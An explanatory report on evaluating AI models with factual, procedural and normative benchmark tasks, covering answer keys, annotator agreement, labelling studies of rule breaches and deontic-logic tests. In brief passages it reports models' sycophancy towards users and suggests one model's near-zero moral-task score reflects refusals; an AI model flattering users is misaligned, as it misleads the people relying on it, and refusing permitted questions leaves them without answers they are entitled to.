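# Evaluating AI models on open-ended normative judgements: factual, procedural and normative benchmark tasks

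## Factual, procedural and normative tasks, and what makes an answer correct

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises that researchers give to an AI model to measure what it can do. The best-known benchmarks for large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply in text) cover mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, and nearly every question in them has an answer that a computer can check. Since about 2020, researchers have also built benchmarks of moral and social judgement, with questions about what someone ought to do or whether what they did was acceptable.

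A benchmark needs a reference answer, the one that counts as correct, to score each question. A chemist can measure the boiling point of ethanol. But if the question is whether a guest was rude to leave a wedding before the speeches, the reference answer has to come from a source such as the benchmark's author, a crowd of paid annotators, a panel of experts or a written rule of etiquette. The answer can differ depending on the source, so a model can do well on one moral benchmark and badly on another even if it judges the same way on both.

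Tasks differ in what makes an answer correct. In a factual task, such as a question about a date, a quantity or an event, an answer is correct if it matches how the world is. In a procedural task, such as a calculation or a proof, the correct answer comes from carrying out a method correctly. A normative task is a question about what someone ought to do or whether an action was acceptable, and an answer can be correct only relative to some standard of conduct.

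Suppose Ana borrows a drill from her neighbour Ben. They agree in writing that she will return it by 6 p.m. on Friday and pay £4 for each day, or part of a day, after that. On Saturday her father comes home from hospital, and Ana keeps the drill to put up a handrail for him. She doesn't call Ben. She brings the drill back at noon on Monday.

The drill came back at noon on Monday, which a doorbell camera could confirm. The fee follows from the agreement. From 6 p.m. on Friday to noon on Monday is 66 hours, or two days and 18 hours. Part of a day counts as a full day, so Ana owes £12 for three days. Anyone who applies the terms to these times correctly will get the same figure.

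Ben and Ana's sister may disagree about whether it was acceptable for Ana to keep the drill over the weekend. Ben may think that she gave her word and that a phone call takes a minute, while her sister may think that no decent neighbour would mind. Both know when the drill came back and can work out the fee. Another fact might change one of their minds, if, say, Ben lost a day's paid work on Saturday because he didn't have the drill, but nothing guarantees that they will agree. Disagreement that remains among informed people who reason well is usually called reasonable disagreement.

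| Question about the drill | What makes an answer correct | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| When did Ana bring it back? | What happened | Factual |
| What does she owe under the agreement? | The terms, correctly applied | Procedural |
| Was it acceptable to keep it over the weekend? | A standard of conduct | Normative |
| Should Ben lend to her again? | A standard of conduct | Normative |
| Do most people on the street think it was acceptable? | What people on the street think | Factual |

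Questions about majority opinion are factual, though they are easy to mistake for normative ones. If 140 out of 200 people on the street think that Ana did nothing wrong, then "most people find it acceptable" is true, and someone who thinks that she behaved badly can consistently agree that it is true. Several widely used test items are of this kind. One example is the causal judgement task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models did poorly. *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) includes the task in a survey of common benchmarks. The model reads a short story, sometimes with a moral element, and has to determine how "a typical person" would answer a question about what caused what, so the reference answer is a fact about typical people.

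Other benchmarks ask a normative question but score the answer against people's opinions. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 38 tasks to see whether the models' ratings of their own effort and ability predict their failures. In the moral reasoning task, the model has to pick the more moral of two statements. In the sample item, one statement describes a girl telling a classmate that she looks as if she has gained weight, and the other describes a teenage girl staring openly at a disfigured woman. The reference answer comes from a consensus of human respondents. The score therefore measures how often the model agrees with most respondents, and a minority answer is marked wrong even if the model argues for it well.

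### Subject matter and the number of right answers

A task's subject does not determine whether it has one right answer. People often assume that moral tasks are open-ended and all others are not, but some moral tasks have a single right answer and some non-moral tasks have none.

A task on a normative subject can still have a single correct answer. How much to punish an offender is a normative question, but *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) presents a benchmark that treats US federal sentencing as a procedural task. The model has to follow a long official manual through many dependent steps, and the correct answer is whatever the manual yields. This doesn't settle whether the resulting sentence is just. The other half of the benchmark is the same kind of exercise applied to clinical coding, which assigns standard diagnosis codes to medical records. Tests of deontic logic, the logic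 of obligation and permission, also combine a normative subject with a single right answer, as in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

BIG-Bench Hard has a film recommendation task in which the model sees a list of films that a user may have liked and picks a new one from four options. The choice isn't a moral one, and the task has a reference answer, but a sensible person might well choose a different film.

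A question can also have one right answer that nobody can check. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a task that includes the question of how often Abraham Lincoln cut his toenails. The true answer is lost, so the reference answer is "Unknown". The same may be true of moral questions. Many philosophers hold that some moral judgements are true, and hardly anyone would defend Ana if she had sold the drill and kept the money. Calling a task normative means that a benchmark's builders can't settle the reference answer by measurement or calculation, and have to say whose standard they are using. It doesn't imply that all answers to the task are equally good.

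Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted their tasks along five axes, with separate axes for the type of knowledge a task needs (factual, conceptual or procedural) and whether it has a single answer that anyone can verify. They call tasks with such an answer objective and the rest subjective. A task whose answer key rests on human consensus counts as subjective, even if a computer can mark it and most people would agree with the key. That seems right for the moral reasoning task, but the rule also covers a good deal that has nothing to do with morals, such as whether a hotel review is positive or negative, because human annotators supply that label too. Their "subjective" category is therefore much wider than "normative". The distinction mattered somewhat in practice, because models' ratings of themselves predicted failure less well on subjective tasks than on objective ones.

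### Partial classifications of tasks

The division into factual, procedural and normative tasks is a working classification, not an established standard. It draws on several other classifications, each of which covers only some of these tasks, and none uses all three labels.

The most systematic classification comes from education research. Bloom's taxonomy, as revised in 2001, sorts learning objectives by type of knowledge and by mental operation. The types of knowledge are factual, conceptual (how facts and ideas relate), procedural (how to do something) and metacognitive (knowledge of one's own thinking). The six mental operations are ranked from lowest to highest: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Huber and Niklaus took the benchmarks in the technical reports of six models from 2023 and 2024, split them into 43 tasks and placed each task in the taxonomy. They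 found 9 factual tasks, 14 procedural, 20 conceptual and no metacognitive ones. By mental operation, they classed 1 task as "remember", 11 as "understand", 15 as "apply", 16 as "analyse" and none as "evaluate" or "create".

"Was this acceptable?" fits most naturally at the "evaluate" level, which the taxonomy reserves for judgements against criteria and standards. The count does not establish that AI companies were not testing normative judgement at all. The evaluate level is broader than ethics, and Huber and Niklaus suggest filling it with fact-checking. They also say that suitable benchmarks exist but developers don't report them consistently. The 43 tasks also leave out MMLU, a large multi-subject exam that appeared in all six reports and whose questions require different operations even within one subject.

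How far can one trust such labels? Two people with a background in computer science labelled the tasks independently and then talked through their differences, and Huber and Niklaus compared the result with labels from four language models. To express how well two sets of labels match, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck:

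$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose Kim and Lee each read 100 stories like the one about the drill and mark each "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Both say "acceptable" for 55 stories and "unacceptable" for 25. Only Kim says "acceptable" for 15, and only Lee does for the other 5. They agree on 80 stories, so $p_o = 0.80$. In total, Kim marks 70 stories "acceptable" and Lee marks 60. By chance, both would say "acceptable" with probability 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 and "unacceptable" with probability 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, so $p_e = 0.54$. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

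The correction matters most when one label is common. Suppose instead that Kim and Lee each mark 90 of the 100 stories "acceptable", agree on 80 of those, and never agree that a story is "unacceptable". They still agree on 80 stories, but $p_e$ is now 0.82 and kappa is −0.11, so they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

Weighted kappa, a common variant, gives partial credit for near misses, such as a label one level off in Bloom's taxonomy. Fleiss' kappa, also common, handles more than two annotators. All versions of kappa measure only consistency. Two annotators whose shared prejudice led them to the same labels would have a kappa of 1, and on a normative question a low kappa may reflect reasonable disagreement rather than carelessness.

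Huber and Niklaus report an average weighted kappa between the human labels and those of the four language models of about 0.63 for the ladder, but only about 0.30 for the type of knowledge. They suspect that the language models are poor at labelling knowledge types. That may be part of the reason, but some of the human labels look odd too. The annotators called a task of sorting words alphabetically "factual", while all four models called it "procedural", which fits the definitions above better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who assigned all labels by majority vote among three language models, report an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.57 across their axes. The borders between kinds of task are not sharp, so some classifications of benchmarks as factual, procedural or normative will be open to dispute.

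A second group of classifications starts from the questions people ask chatbots or each other. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,077 real information-seeking queries as either factoid (1,162) or analytical (1,915). A factoid query has an answer that a single authoritative source can confirm. All other queries are analytical, and the annotation guidelines list four kinds: requests for instructions, comparisons, predictions, and subjective questions such as "Should I do X?". Three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 on these labels. On moral values and religion, 117 queries were factoid and 422 analytical, so people who ask chatbots about these topics mostly want more than a fact. The models' failures, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), were mostly more frequent on analytical queries. The scheme is too coarse for this report because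 it gives "How do I configure this router?" and "Should I leave my husband?" the same label.

*Controllable Open-ended Question Generation with A New Question Type Ontology* (Cao and Wang, 2021) sorts 4,959 questions from Reddit and Yahoo Answers into ten types. Three of these roughly match factual, procedural and normative tasks. "Verification" questions are about whether something is true, "procedural" questions are about the methods or tools for reaching an outcome, and "judgmental" questions call for the answerer's own opinion. The most important mismatch for scoring is that the judgmental type groups "Was Ana wrong?" with "What is your favourite film?", as if any sincere answer to either would do. A benchmark that marks answers to the question about Ana as right or wrong assumes that they are more than opinions.

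Studies of how language models work internally tend to use two categories. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides 24 benchmarks into knowledge-centric and reasoning-centric ones, according to how much a model has to transform information between recalling it and answering. It treats the labels as tendencies on a continuum. Recalling when the drill came back would be near the knowledge end and working out the fee nearer the reasoning end, but the scheme does not capture what makes the question about Ana's conduct different. Researchers also disagree about where procedures belong. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) contrasts factual knowledge with the ability to find and apply procedural rules, and provides 3.37 million questions to test that ability. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) groups factual recall and the execution of procedures together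 as "non-reasoning" and uses them as a control group for harder problems.

### Two senses of "procedural"

In a procedural task, the model has to carry out a method. Some writing on AI and ethics uses "procedural" differently, to describe an evaluation that scores the steps of moral reasoning and not just the conclusion. MoReBench, a benchmark that scores written moral reasoning, uses the word this way. "Process-focused evaluation" is a clearer term for this second sense.

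The two senses are independent. A teacher who gives marks for working in a maths exam is using process-focused evaluation on a procedural task. A benchmark that records only the model's verdict (its final judgement, such as "acceptable" or "at fault") tests a normative task but not the process behind the answer.

The drill example shows why someone might want to look at a model's process even when the answer is a number. A model might count the calendar days after Friday (Saturday, Sunday, Monday) and arrive at three days and £12. The fee is right but the method is wrong, because under the agreement a day runs from 6 p.m. to 6 p.m. If Ana had returned the drill at 8 p.m. on Monday, the correct fee would be £16, but the model would still have answered £12. A score based on final answers catches this error only if the benchmark includes a case like that. Looking at the reasons is also useful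 for judging Ana's conduct, because people who can't agree on the verdict may still agree that an answer is poor if it ignores her father or the missing phone call.

Ceron and colleagues, like Cao and Wang, use "procedural question" more loosely to mean a request for instructions. The person who answers describes a method but doesn't have to carry it out, and the quality of the description depends largely on whether the steps work, which is a question of fact.

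### How researchers score answers

Multiple choice is the easiest format to score. The model picks from a fixed list, and a program compares the pick with the reference answer. Guessing gives a known baseline, which is 25% with four options. However, the model can't give an answer that the author didn't think of, and it has no room to say "it depends". A forced-choice prompt goes further by requiring the model to pick one of the options and forbidding it to abstain or qualify its answer.

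Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that two models used the option to abstain very differently. When the prompt allowed abstaining, Gemini 3.0 Flash declined 58% of the questions in the moral reasoning task and less than 1% of a set of very hard maths questions, while GPT 5.2 mini declined none of the moral questions and 19% of the maths. Without the option to abstain, Gemini matched the reference answer on 58% of the moral questions and only 21% of the maths, so it abstained more on the task where it matched the reference answer more often. The reported rates suggest that the moral set had only 43 questions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between the two models is still hard to attribute to chance.

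A free-form answer is one that the model writes in its own words. It leaves room for conditions and reasons, but someone has to read and mark it. Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. Some judging tasks are much harder than others. Huber and Niklaus gave their judge the task, the intended solution and the model's solution, and had it decide whether the model had solved the task. They checked a small sample by hand and found no errors, which is unsurprising because the judge had the right answer. Ceron and colleagues used LLM judges for six qualities of an answer, including sycophancy and bias towards the United States. Those judges had a description of the fault to look for but no reference answer to compare with.

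A rubric divides the judgement into criteria, often weighted, that a human or an LLM judge marks one at a time. A rubric for the question about Ana might give 3 points for noticing that she broke an agreed deadline, 3 for weighing her father's need and 2 for pointing out that she could have called. An answer that covers the deadline and her father but not the call gets 6 points out of 8, or 75%. Two answers with opposite verdicts can get the same score, which is useful where people reasonably disagree. But the score depends on the chosen criteria and weights. If the phone call were worth 6 points and her father's need 1, the same answer would get 4 out of 10. Whoever writes the rubric therefore makes a normative judgement about what matters in the case, even though the rubric doesn't prescribe a verdict.

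All of these formats raise the issue of construct validity, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Wang and colleagues raise a version of it for ordinary benchmarks: a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. Moral benchmarks have this problem and others. A test called "moral reasoning" whose reference answers come from a poll may be measuring how well a model predicts polls. A very low score may also reflect something other than moral judgement. With no option to abstain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the reference answer on only 2% of the moral questions that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used. The sample item has two options, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The low score seems more likely to come from refusals, or from answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise, than from a model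 that nearly always prefers the worse act.

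## Labelling the same item for a fact and for a breach of a rule

Many datasets get their reference answers from paid labellers, and labels that describe an item are easier to get than labels that judge it. One shortcut is to collect descriptions and infer the judgements from them. If a school bans fried food, for example, its software supplier can ask people which photos show fried food and have a program mark those meals as breaches. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people report a forbidden feature more often than they report a breach of the rule that forbids it, so the shortcut gives different verdicts from asking about the breach directly.

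### The experiment

The team wrote four fictional codes modelled on real ones. Each code lists three features, and an object with any one of them breaks the code. For each code, they picked 2,000 photos or comments from existing datasets.

| Dataset | Features that break the code | Extra breaches when people labelled features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school dress code) | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or short skirt | Under 8 points |
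| Comment (forum guidelines) | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender and the like; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |
| Meal (school meals policy) | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet (dogs in a block of flats) | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |

The labellers were 3,373 people in the United States and Canada who worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The feature group never saw the code. Their prompt asked them to "identify some attributes of" the object through three yes/no questions, one per feature, and a program recorded a breach if they answered yes to any of them. The rule group read the code first, answered yes or no to whether the object broke it, and then marked which features justified the answer. MIT News' *Study* illustrates the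 difference with one labeller who decides whether a text contains obscene language and another who decides whether it violates the platform's policy on explicit language.

Twenty people in each group labelled every object, which comes to 40,000 verdicts per group for each dataset. Nobody could join both groups for the same dataset.

In all four datasets, the feature group's answers produced more breaches. A gap of this size can change a reference answer. Suppose 12 of 20 people in the feature group call the skirt in a photo short, while 9 of 20 in the rule group say the same outfit breaks the dress code. A benchmark that uses the majority label would record a breach from the feature group's answers but not from the rule group's.

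### The step that fails

The shortcut relies on an argument that looks too simple to go wrong:

1. The code forbids short skirts.
2. Labellers say that this skirt is short.
3. So labellers would say that this outfit breaks the code.

The second line above reports what people said when asked for a description. The third line follows only if they would still call the skirt short when they knew their answer would decide whether the outfit breaks the code. The inference looks safe because it resembles a valid argument, which is that if the code forbids short skirts and this skirt is short, the outfit breaks the code.

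The results count against that assumption. The rule group reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the feature group did. The rule group also seems less willing to call the skirt short, so the gap doesn't come only from people who agree that it is short and excuse it anyway.

It's harder to tell whether labellers reach the verdict or the reasons first. The rule group gave its reasons after its verdict, so some labellers may have decided the outfit was allowed and then chosen reasons to fit. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether that would be a mistake. Juries usually announce a verdict without separate findings of fact, and justices of the US Supreme Court vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons.

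Their suggested explanation is about the cost of errors. A wrong description is just wrong, but a wrong finding of breach may harm someone. Let $p$ be how sure a labeller is that "short" fits the skirt, $c_1$ the cost of reporting a breach that isn't there, and $c_2$ the cost of missing a real one. Saying yes has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_1$ and saying no has an expected cost of $p\,c_2$, so she should say yes only if

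$$p > \frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2}$$

If a false accusation and a missed breach are equally bad, the threshold for labelling a breach is 0.5. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.75. A labeller who is 60% sure that the skirt is short would then call it short but say that the outfit complies. She is equally sure about the skirt in both answers and only applies a different threshold.

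This account predicts that the two groups will agree on clear cases and differ on borderline ones. The meal results roughly fit that prediction. The groups differed significantly on 37.8% of all meals, and on 63% of the contested ones, where at least a fifth of the feature group's labels disagreed with the rest. The account fits less well with the differences between datasets. If people are lenient because they fear wronging someone, the gap should be widest for outfits and comments, where the code applies to a person's own conduct. It was widest for meals and dogs. Perhaps "large" and "high sugar" are harder to judge than "obscene", but the experiment didn't vary difficulty separately. Balagopalan told MIT News that the team had not explicitly tested why the gap arises.

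Another possible explanation is that people interpret a rule by its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments with a rule that bans shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the text of the rule but leaves the floor clean, while a visitor with filthy bare feet obeys the text but dirties the floor. A labeller who thinks this way might pass a high-sugar meal if it is high in sugar only because it is mostly fruit. On its own, though, this would lead people to say "high in sugar, but allowed", whereas the rule group also reported the features themselves less often.

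### Noise, vague words and missing context

One published measure of the gap could reflect only noise. The average absolute difference between the groups, which ignores direction, was about 10 points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. Small samples produce absolute differences even when there is no real difference between the groups. If exactly half of the population would call an item a breach, two random groups of 20 people will differ on it by about 13 points on average.

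The differences in the table above record direction as well as size, so random differences mostly cancel when averaged over 2,000 items. A consistent gap of 15 to 20 points is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for comments is weaker and rests on the average, because only 3.5% of comments individually showed a significant difference, at a threshold that can flag up to 5% by chance.

A subtler version of the objection is that the feature group had three chances to say yes and the rule group only one. If careless labellers wrongly say yes to 5% of questions, they will give at least one wrong yes across three questions 14% of the time ($1 - 0.95^3$), and the program will record a breach. That alone could create a gap of about 9 percentage points between the groups. The feature-by-feature comparison is the best reply because it compares single answers from each group, and the feature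 group still said yes more often for 11 of the 12 features.

Vague words alone don't explain the result either. Labellers will disagree about "short" and "large" because these words have no exact limits, but both groups judged the same words. Vagueness would make answers vary within both groups without making one group's answers lower than the other's.

The rule group knew more about the setting, which could have affected its labels, since skin exposure that is unremarkable at a party may seem high in an office. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited a third group, which labelled features with a hint about the setting, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Its labels still differed significantly from the rule group's in every dataset. For meals and dogs, the hint made no significant difference to the feature labels. For comments, it raised the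 share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%, whereas the share should have fallen if missing context had caused the difference.

In two smaller checks on subsamples, asking whether an object complied with the code, rather than whether it violated it, also made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict.

The size of the gap may be different in practice. It would probably be smaller in a random sample of office outfits, because the team chose objects that arguably had at least one forbidden feature. All the labellers came from one platform, and their labels had no consequences for any real tenant or pupil.

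### Models trained on each kind of label

The team then trained image and text classifiers on either the feature labels or the rule group's labels, and tested how well they matched the rule group's verdicts on new items. Classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate in all four datasets and wrongly flagged more items as breaking the rule. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. On the comments, replacing the small text model with a larger one improved accuracy by about 2%, while keeping the small model and switching to the rule group's labels improved it by 5.5%. However, results on that dataset varied a good deal from run to run.

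Classifiers predictably do better on the kind of label they learned from, so the size and direction of the drop in performance are more informative than the drop itself. These classifiers' verdicts were consistently harsher than people's. A benchmark with the same flaw in its answer key would mark a model wrong for giving the verdict that most people give.

Balagopalan and colleagues therefore want dataset builders to publish the exact question that labellers answered. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues had already urged builders to choose between inviting labellers' own beliefs and training labellers to apply one belief set out in guidelines, and to document that choice. This doesn't remove the problem here, because a labeller can follow detailed guidelines on what counts as hateful and still only describe a comment,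 without deciding whether it breaks the forum's rules.

### Whether language models separate the two kinds of question

The classifiers in that experiment reproduced whatever labels they were given. A general language model can be asked either question directly, and its answers also depend on how the question is presented. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested how models judge whether the 57 rules in OpenAI's model spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, have been broken. The models found a rule broken less often when they saw it within the full set of rules than when they saw it alone. This differs from the effect in people, because the models were asked about a breach both times, but in both cases the verdict changes while the rule and the scenario stay the same.

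Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied the models' internal workings. Earlier work had found components that change a model's answers to moral prompts. These components might respond to moral content, to any normative judgement, or merely to the word "morally" in the prompt.

They wrote 282 minimal pairs to separate these possibilities. Each pair is a short phrase in two versions that differ by a word or so. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other normative pairs involve prudence, taste, the use of evidence or etiquette, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party. Descriptive pairs, such as the harvest after steady rain and after severe drought, involve no judgement of anyone's conduct. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. The team kept 227, of which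 80 were moral, 107 normative in another way and 40 descriptive.

They showed each phrase to 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and inspect) with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The phrase ended in "is morally" or just "is", and the model's answer was the probability of 14 approving next words minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The main test concerned attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words. The team ran the worse version of a pair, copied in one head's output from the better version, and recorded how far the answer moved. If $e_{ih}$ is that movement for pair $i$ and head $h$, the head's share is

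$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

where the sum runs over all heads in the model. Using shares matters because some pairs move every head more than others do. In one small Llama model, a raw comparison with an older set of controls had made 442 of 512 heads look significantly more moral than not. Those controls ended in phrases like "is typically" and used different answer words. Against normative pairs with the same ending and the same answer words, the average excess on moral pairs almost vanished.

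For each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads that had seemed most related to morality on earlier pairs and measured their combined share on the new ones. A ratio of 1 means the heads matter equally for both kinds of pair.

| Comparison of the ten heads' share | Ending in "is morally" | Ending in "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral against other normative pairs | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Other normative pairs against descriptive pairs about things | 1.19 | 1.21 |
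| Other normative pairs against descriptive pairs about people | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The "moral" heads are thus no more specific to morality than to prudence or etiquette. The last row is the most relevant to facts and norms. The team added it because the original descriptive pairs were all about things, while the normative pairs were about people. The extra pairs describe good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads respond to a lost raffle as they do to a breach of etiquette, so the apparent line between norms and descriptions was, in that condition, a line between people and things.

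Another test used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features. Features that had seemed to detect morality mostly detected the word "morally". When a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally", they activated at 70 to 99% of their strength on moral phrases, and they barely activated on moral phrases without the word.

The models can still distinguish the categories. When prompted with "is a matter of" after a few examples, they gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen (moral, prudential and so on) 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In seven of eight smaller models, removing the internal direction that carries this information weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11%. A model can therefore represent a question as moral while answering it with largely the same components it uses for any other good-or-bad question.

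None of this shows whether language models share the rule group's leniency. Even the descriptive pairs called for a good-or-bad word, so no pair compared "is the skirt short?" with "does it break the code?". The models were also small by 2026 standards and were completing phrases, not holding a conversation. When they had to choose between two options labelled A and B, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models, so the finding may not carry over to multiple-choice tests.

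### Sorting survey questions

Researchers who want only normative material can also try to filter out factual questions beforehand. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) did this for a dataset of about 500,000 artificial examples meant to teach models the values of people in 20 countries. It drew on the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries and mixes questions about values with questions about the state of the world.

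They arranged the survey into 59 groups of related questions and sorted the groups into categories from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Prescriptive beliefs are about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. Descriptive beliefs are about how the world is, such as whether an election is rigged. Primitive beliefs are basic convictions, such as belief in God. The team also put personal practices in this last category, such as how often someone attends religious services. They kept only prescriptive beliefs because the others don't specify what an AI should recommend in a dilemma about values.

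Two authors independently labelled all 59 groups and agreed on 47 of them (79.7%, Cohen's kappa 0.65). They first kept the 35 groups that either of them had called prescriptive, then reviewed the other 24, keeping 6 and dropping 18, which left 41 groups. The procedure favours inclusion, since one vote out of two was enough to keep a group. This is reasonable if the worst outcome is losing good material, but some of the 41 groups may have been included because of one reader's interpretation.

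The twelve disagreements indicate how hard the sorting is, even with written definitions and whole groups of questions to look at. It is hard partly because some descriptive words have a standard built into them. Agarwal and colleagues class the question of whether elections are fair as descriptive, but two people could agree about how officials counted the votes and how much airtime each party got, and still disagree about whether the election was fair. Much the same is true of "obscene" in the codes for comments and "well groomed" in the codes for dogs.

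The filter also does not affect which answers are right. A language model turns each respondent's survey answers into requests for advice, each with a preferred and a dispreferred reply. The preferred reply is the one that matches what the respondent said. For example, if a respondent considers bribery justifiable, the preferred reply defends it.

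## Questions about obligation that have one right answer

Some questions about obligation have a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values, because answering them only requires working out what follows from a rule. For example, people may dispute whether Ana must return the drill on Friday, but if she must, then she is allowed to, and anyone who accepts the obligation but denies the permission has made a mistake in logic.

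### Deontic logic

Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Logicians write $OA$ for "A is obligatory" and $PA$ for "A is permissible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the standard system, which defines permission and prohibition in terms of obligation. An act is permissible if there is no obligation to refrain from it ($PA = \neg O\neg A$), and forbidden if there is ($O\neg A$).

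Here are a valid and an invalid inference:

- **Valid** ($OA \Rightarrow PA$): Ana must return the drill. Therefore, Ana is allowed to return the drill.
- **Invalid** ($\neg OA \Rightarrow \neg PA$): Ana doesn't have to call Ben. Therefore, Ana isn't allowed to call Ben.

A reader can check these inferences by imagining every way events could go and discarding those in which someone breaks a rule. An act is obligatory if it happens in all the remaining cases and permissible if it happens in at least one. The standard system assumes that at least one case remains, so if Ana returns the drill in all of them, she returns it in at least one, and the inference about the drill holds. The inference about the phone call fails if Ana calls Ben in some of the remaining cases but not others, because calling is then permissible but not obligatory.

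This task is procedural even though its subject is normative, because applying the method correctly gives the answer. A grader can therefore mark the answers without needing an opinion about borrowing.

The method sometimes conflicts with ordinary judgement. In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out that "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it", because anyone who posts the letter has posted it or burned it. Most people reject this inference, which sounds as if burning the letter would be enough. Conversely, most people infer "you may have cake" from "you may have cake or fruit", but the standard system doesn't allow that step. Whoever writes an answer key for such items has to choose between the standard system's answer and the ordinary one.

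### Reasoning about duty and reasoning about knowledge

The Keio University team behind *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* gave models two tasks. In the deontic logic task, a model reads one premise and has to say whether a conclusion follows. The 640 problems cover eleven logical forms, including those above. The syllogism task has 480 problems with two premises each, such as:

- **Valid:** All first-year students must submit assignments. Mia is not required to submit assignments. Therefore, Mia is not a first-year student.
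- **Invalid:** If Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments. Mia is not a first-year student. Therefore, she is not required to submit assignments. (She might have to for some other reason.)

The team also wrote 480 epistemic problems per task, which are about knowledge and belief. These problems replace "obligatory" with "certain" and "permissible" with "possible", so "it is certain that the climate is changing" implies "it is possible that the climate is changing". Comparing problems of the same form should show whether models reason better about duties or about knowledge.

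Five models took the tests, with these accuracies when the prompt contained no solved examples. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Model | Deontic logic task, all forms: normative / epistemic | Eight matched forms only: normative / epistemic | Syllogisms: normative / epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% / 94% | 91% / 94% | 78% / 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81% / 85% | 87% / 85% | 70% / 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% / 92% | 92% / 92% | 71% / unclear |
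| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 76% | 74% / 76% | 56% / 57% |
| Phi-4 | 83% / 92% | 83% / 92% | 76% / 75% |

(The published syllogism totals for Llama 3.3 70B duplicate the smaller Llama's, evidently by mistake. The 71% is the average of its scores on different kinds of content.)

On syllogisms, the two GPT models did clearly better on normative problems, while Phi-4 and the smaller Llama did about equally well on both kinds. In the deontic logic task, all five models did worse on normative problems. This counts against the idea that normative reasoning is a single ability, because such an ability should help in both tasks.

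The answer key explains much of the deficit in the deontic logic task, though. Three of the eleven normative forms have no epistemic counterpart: Ross's inference and two about permission to do one thing or another. For all three, the key marks the intuitive answer as correct, not the one given by the standard system. Llama 3.3 70B scored 10% on Ross's inference because it gave the standard system's answer 90% of the time. On the eight forms that the two sets share, the average gap shrinks from about 8 points to 2.5, and only Phi-4 still does much worse on the normative versions.

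The gap also depends on the prompt. With one solved example of each form, three of the five models did better on normative problems than on epistemic ones, and GPT-4o rose from 40% to 100% on Ross's inference. One of those examples was Ross's letter, marked as invalid, so the models may simply have learned which standard the answer key used.

Scores also varied widely within the normative problems. GPT-4o got only 57% on inferences from "must" to "may" but 100% on inferences from "not allowed" to "not required", even though the two are logically equivalent. The errors were partly due to wording. For example, GPT-4o denied that "you must take care of your health" implies "you can choose to take care of your health", on the grounds that a choice is optional. That seems a sensible reading of the English, so the item is arguably at fault. But the dataset also uses several other phrases for permission,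 so this one may not account for all the errors.

### Two answer keys for the same inference

The same group has since published a dataset of 200 problems, each labelled for both formal validity and whether people would accept the inference in everyday life (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026, *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*). They tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and three other models.

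The reasoning models were nearly perfect where the formal-logic and everyday labels agree. Where the labels differ, these models tended to follow formal logic. On Ross's inference, models matched the everyday label less than half the time, and a textbook answer key would have marked most of their answers correct. Instructions to judge by plausibility and common sense only partly shifted the answers.

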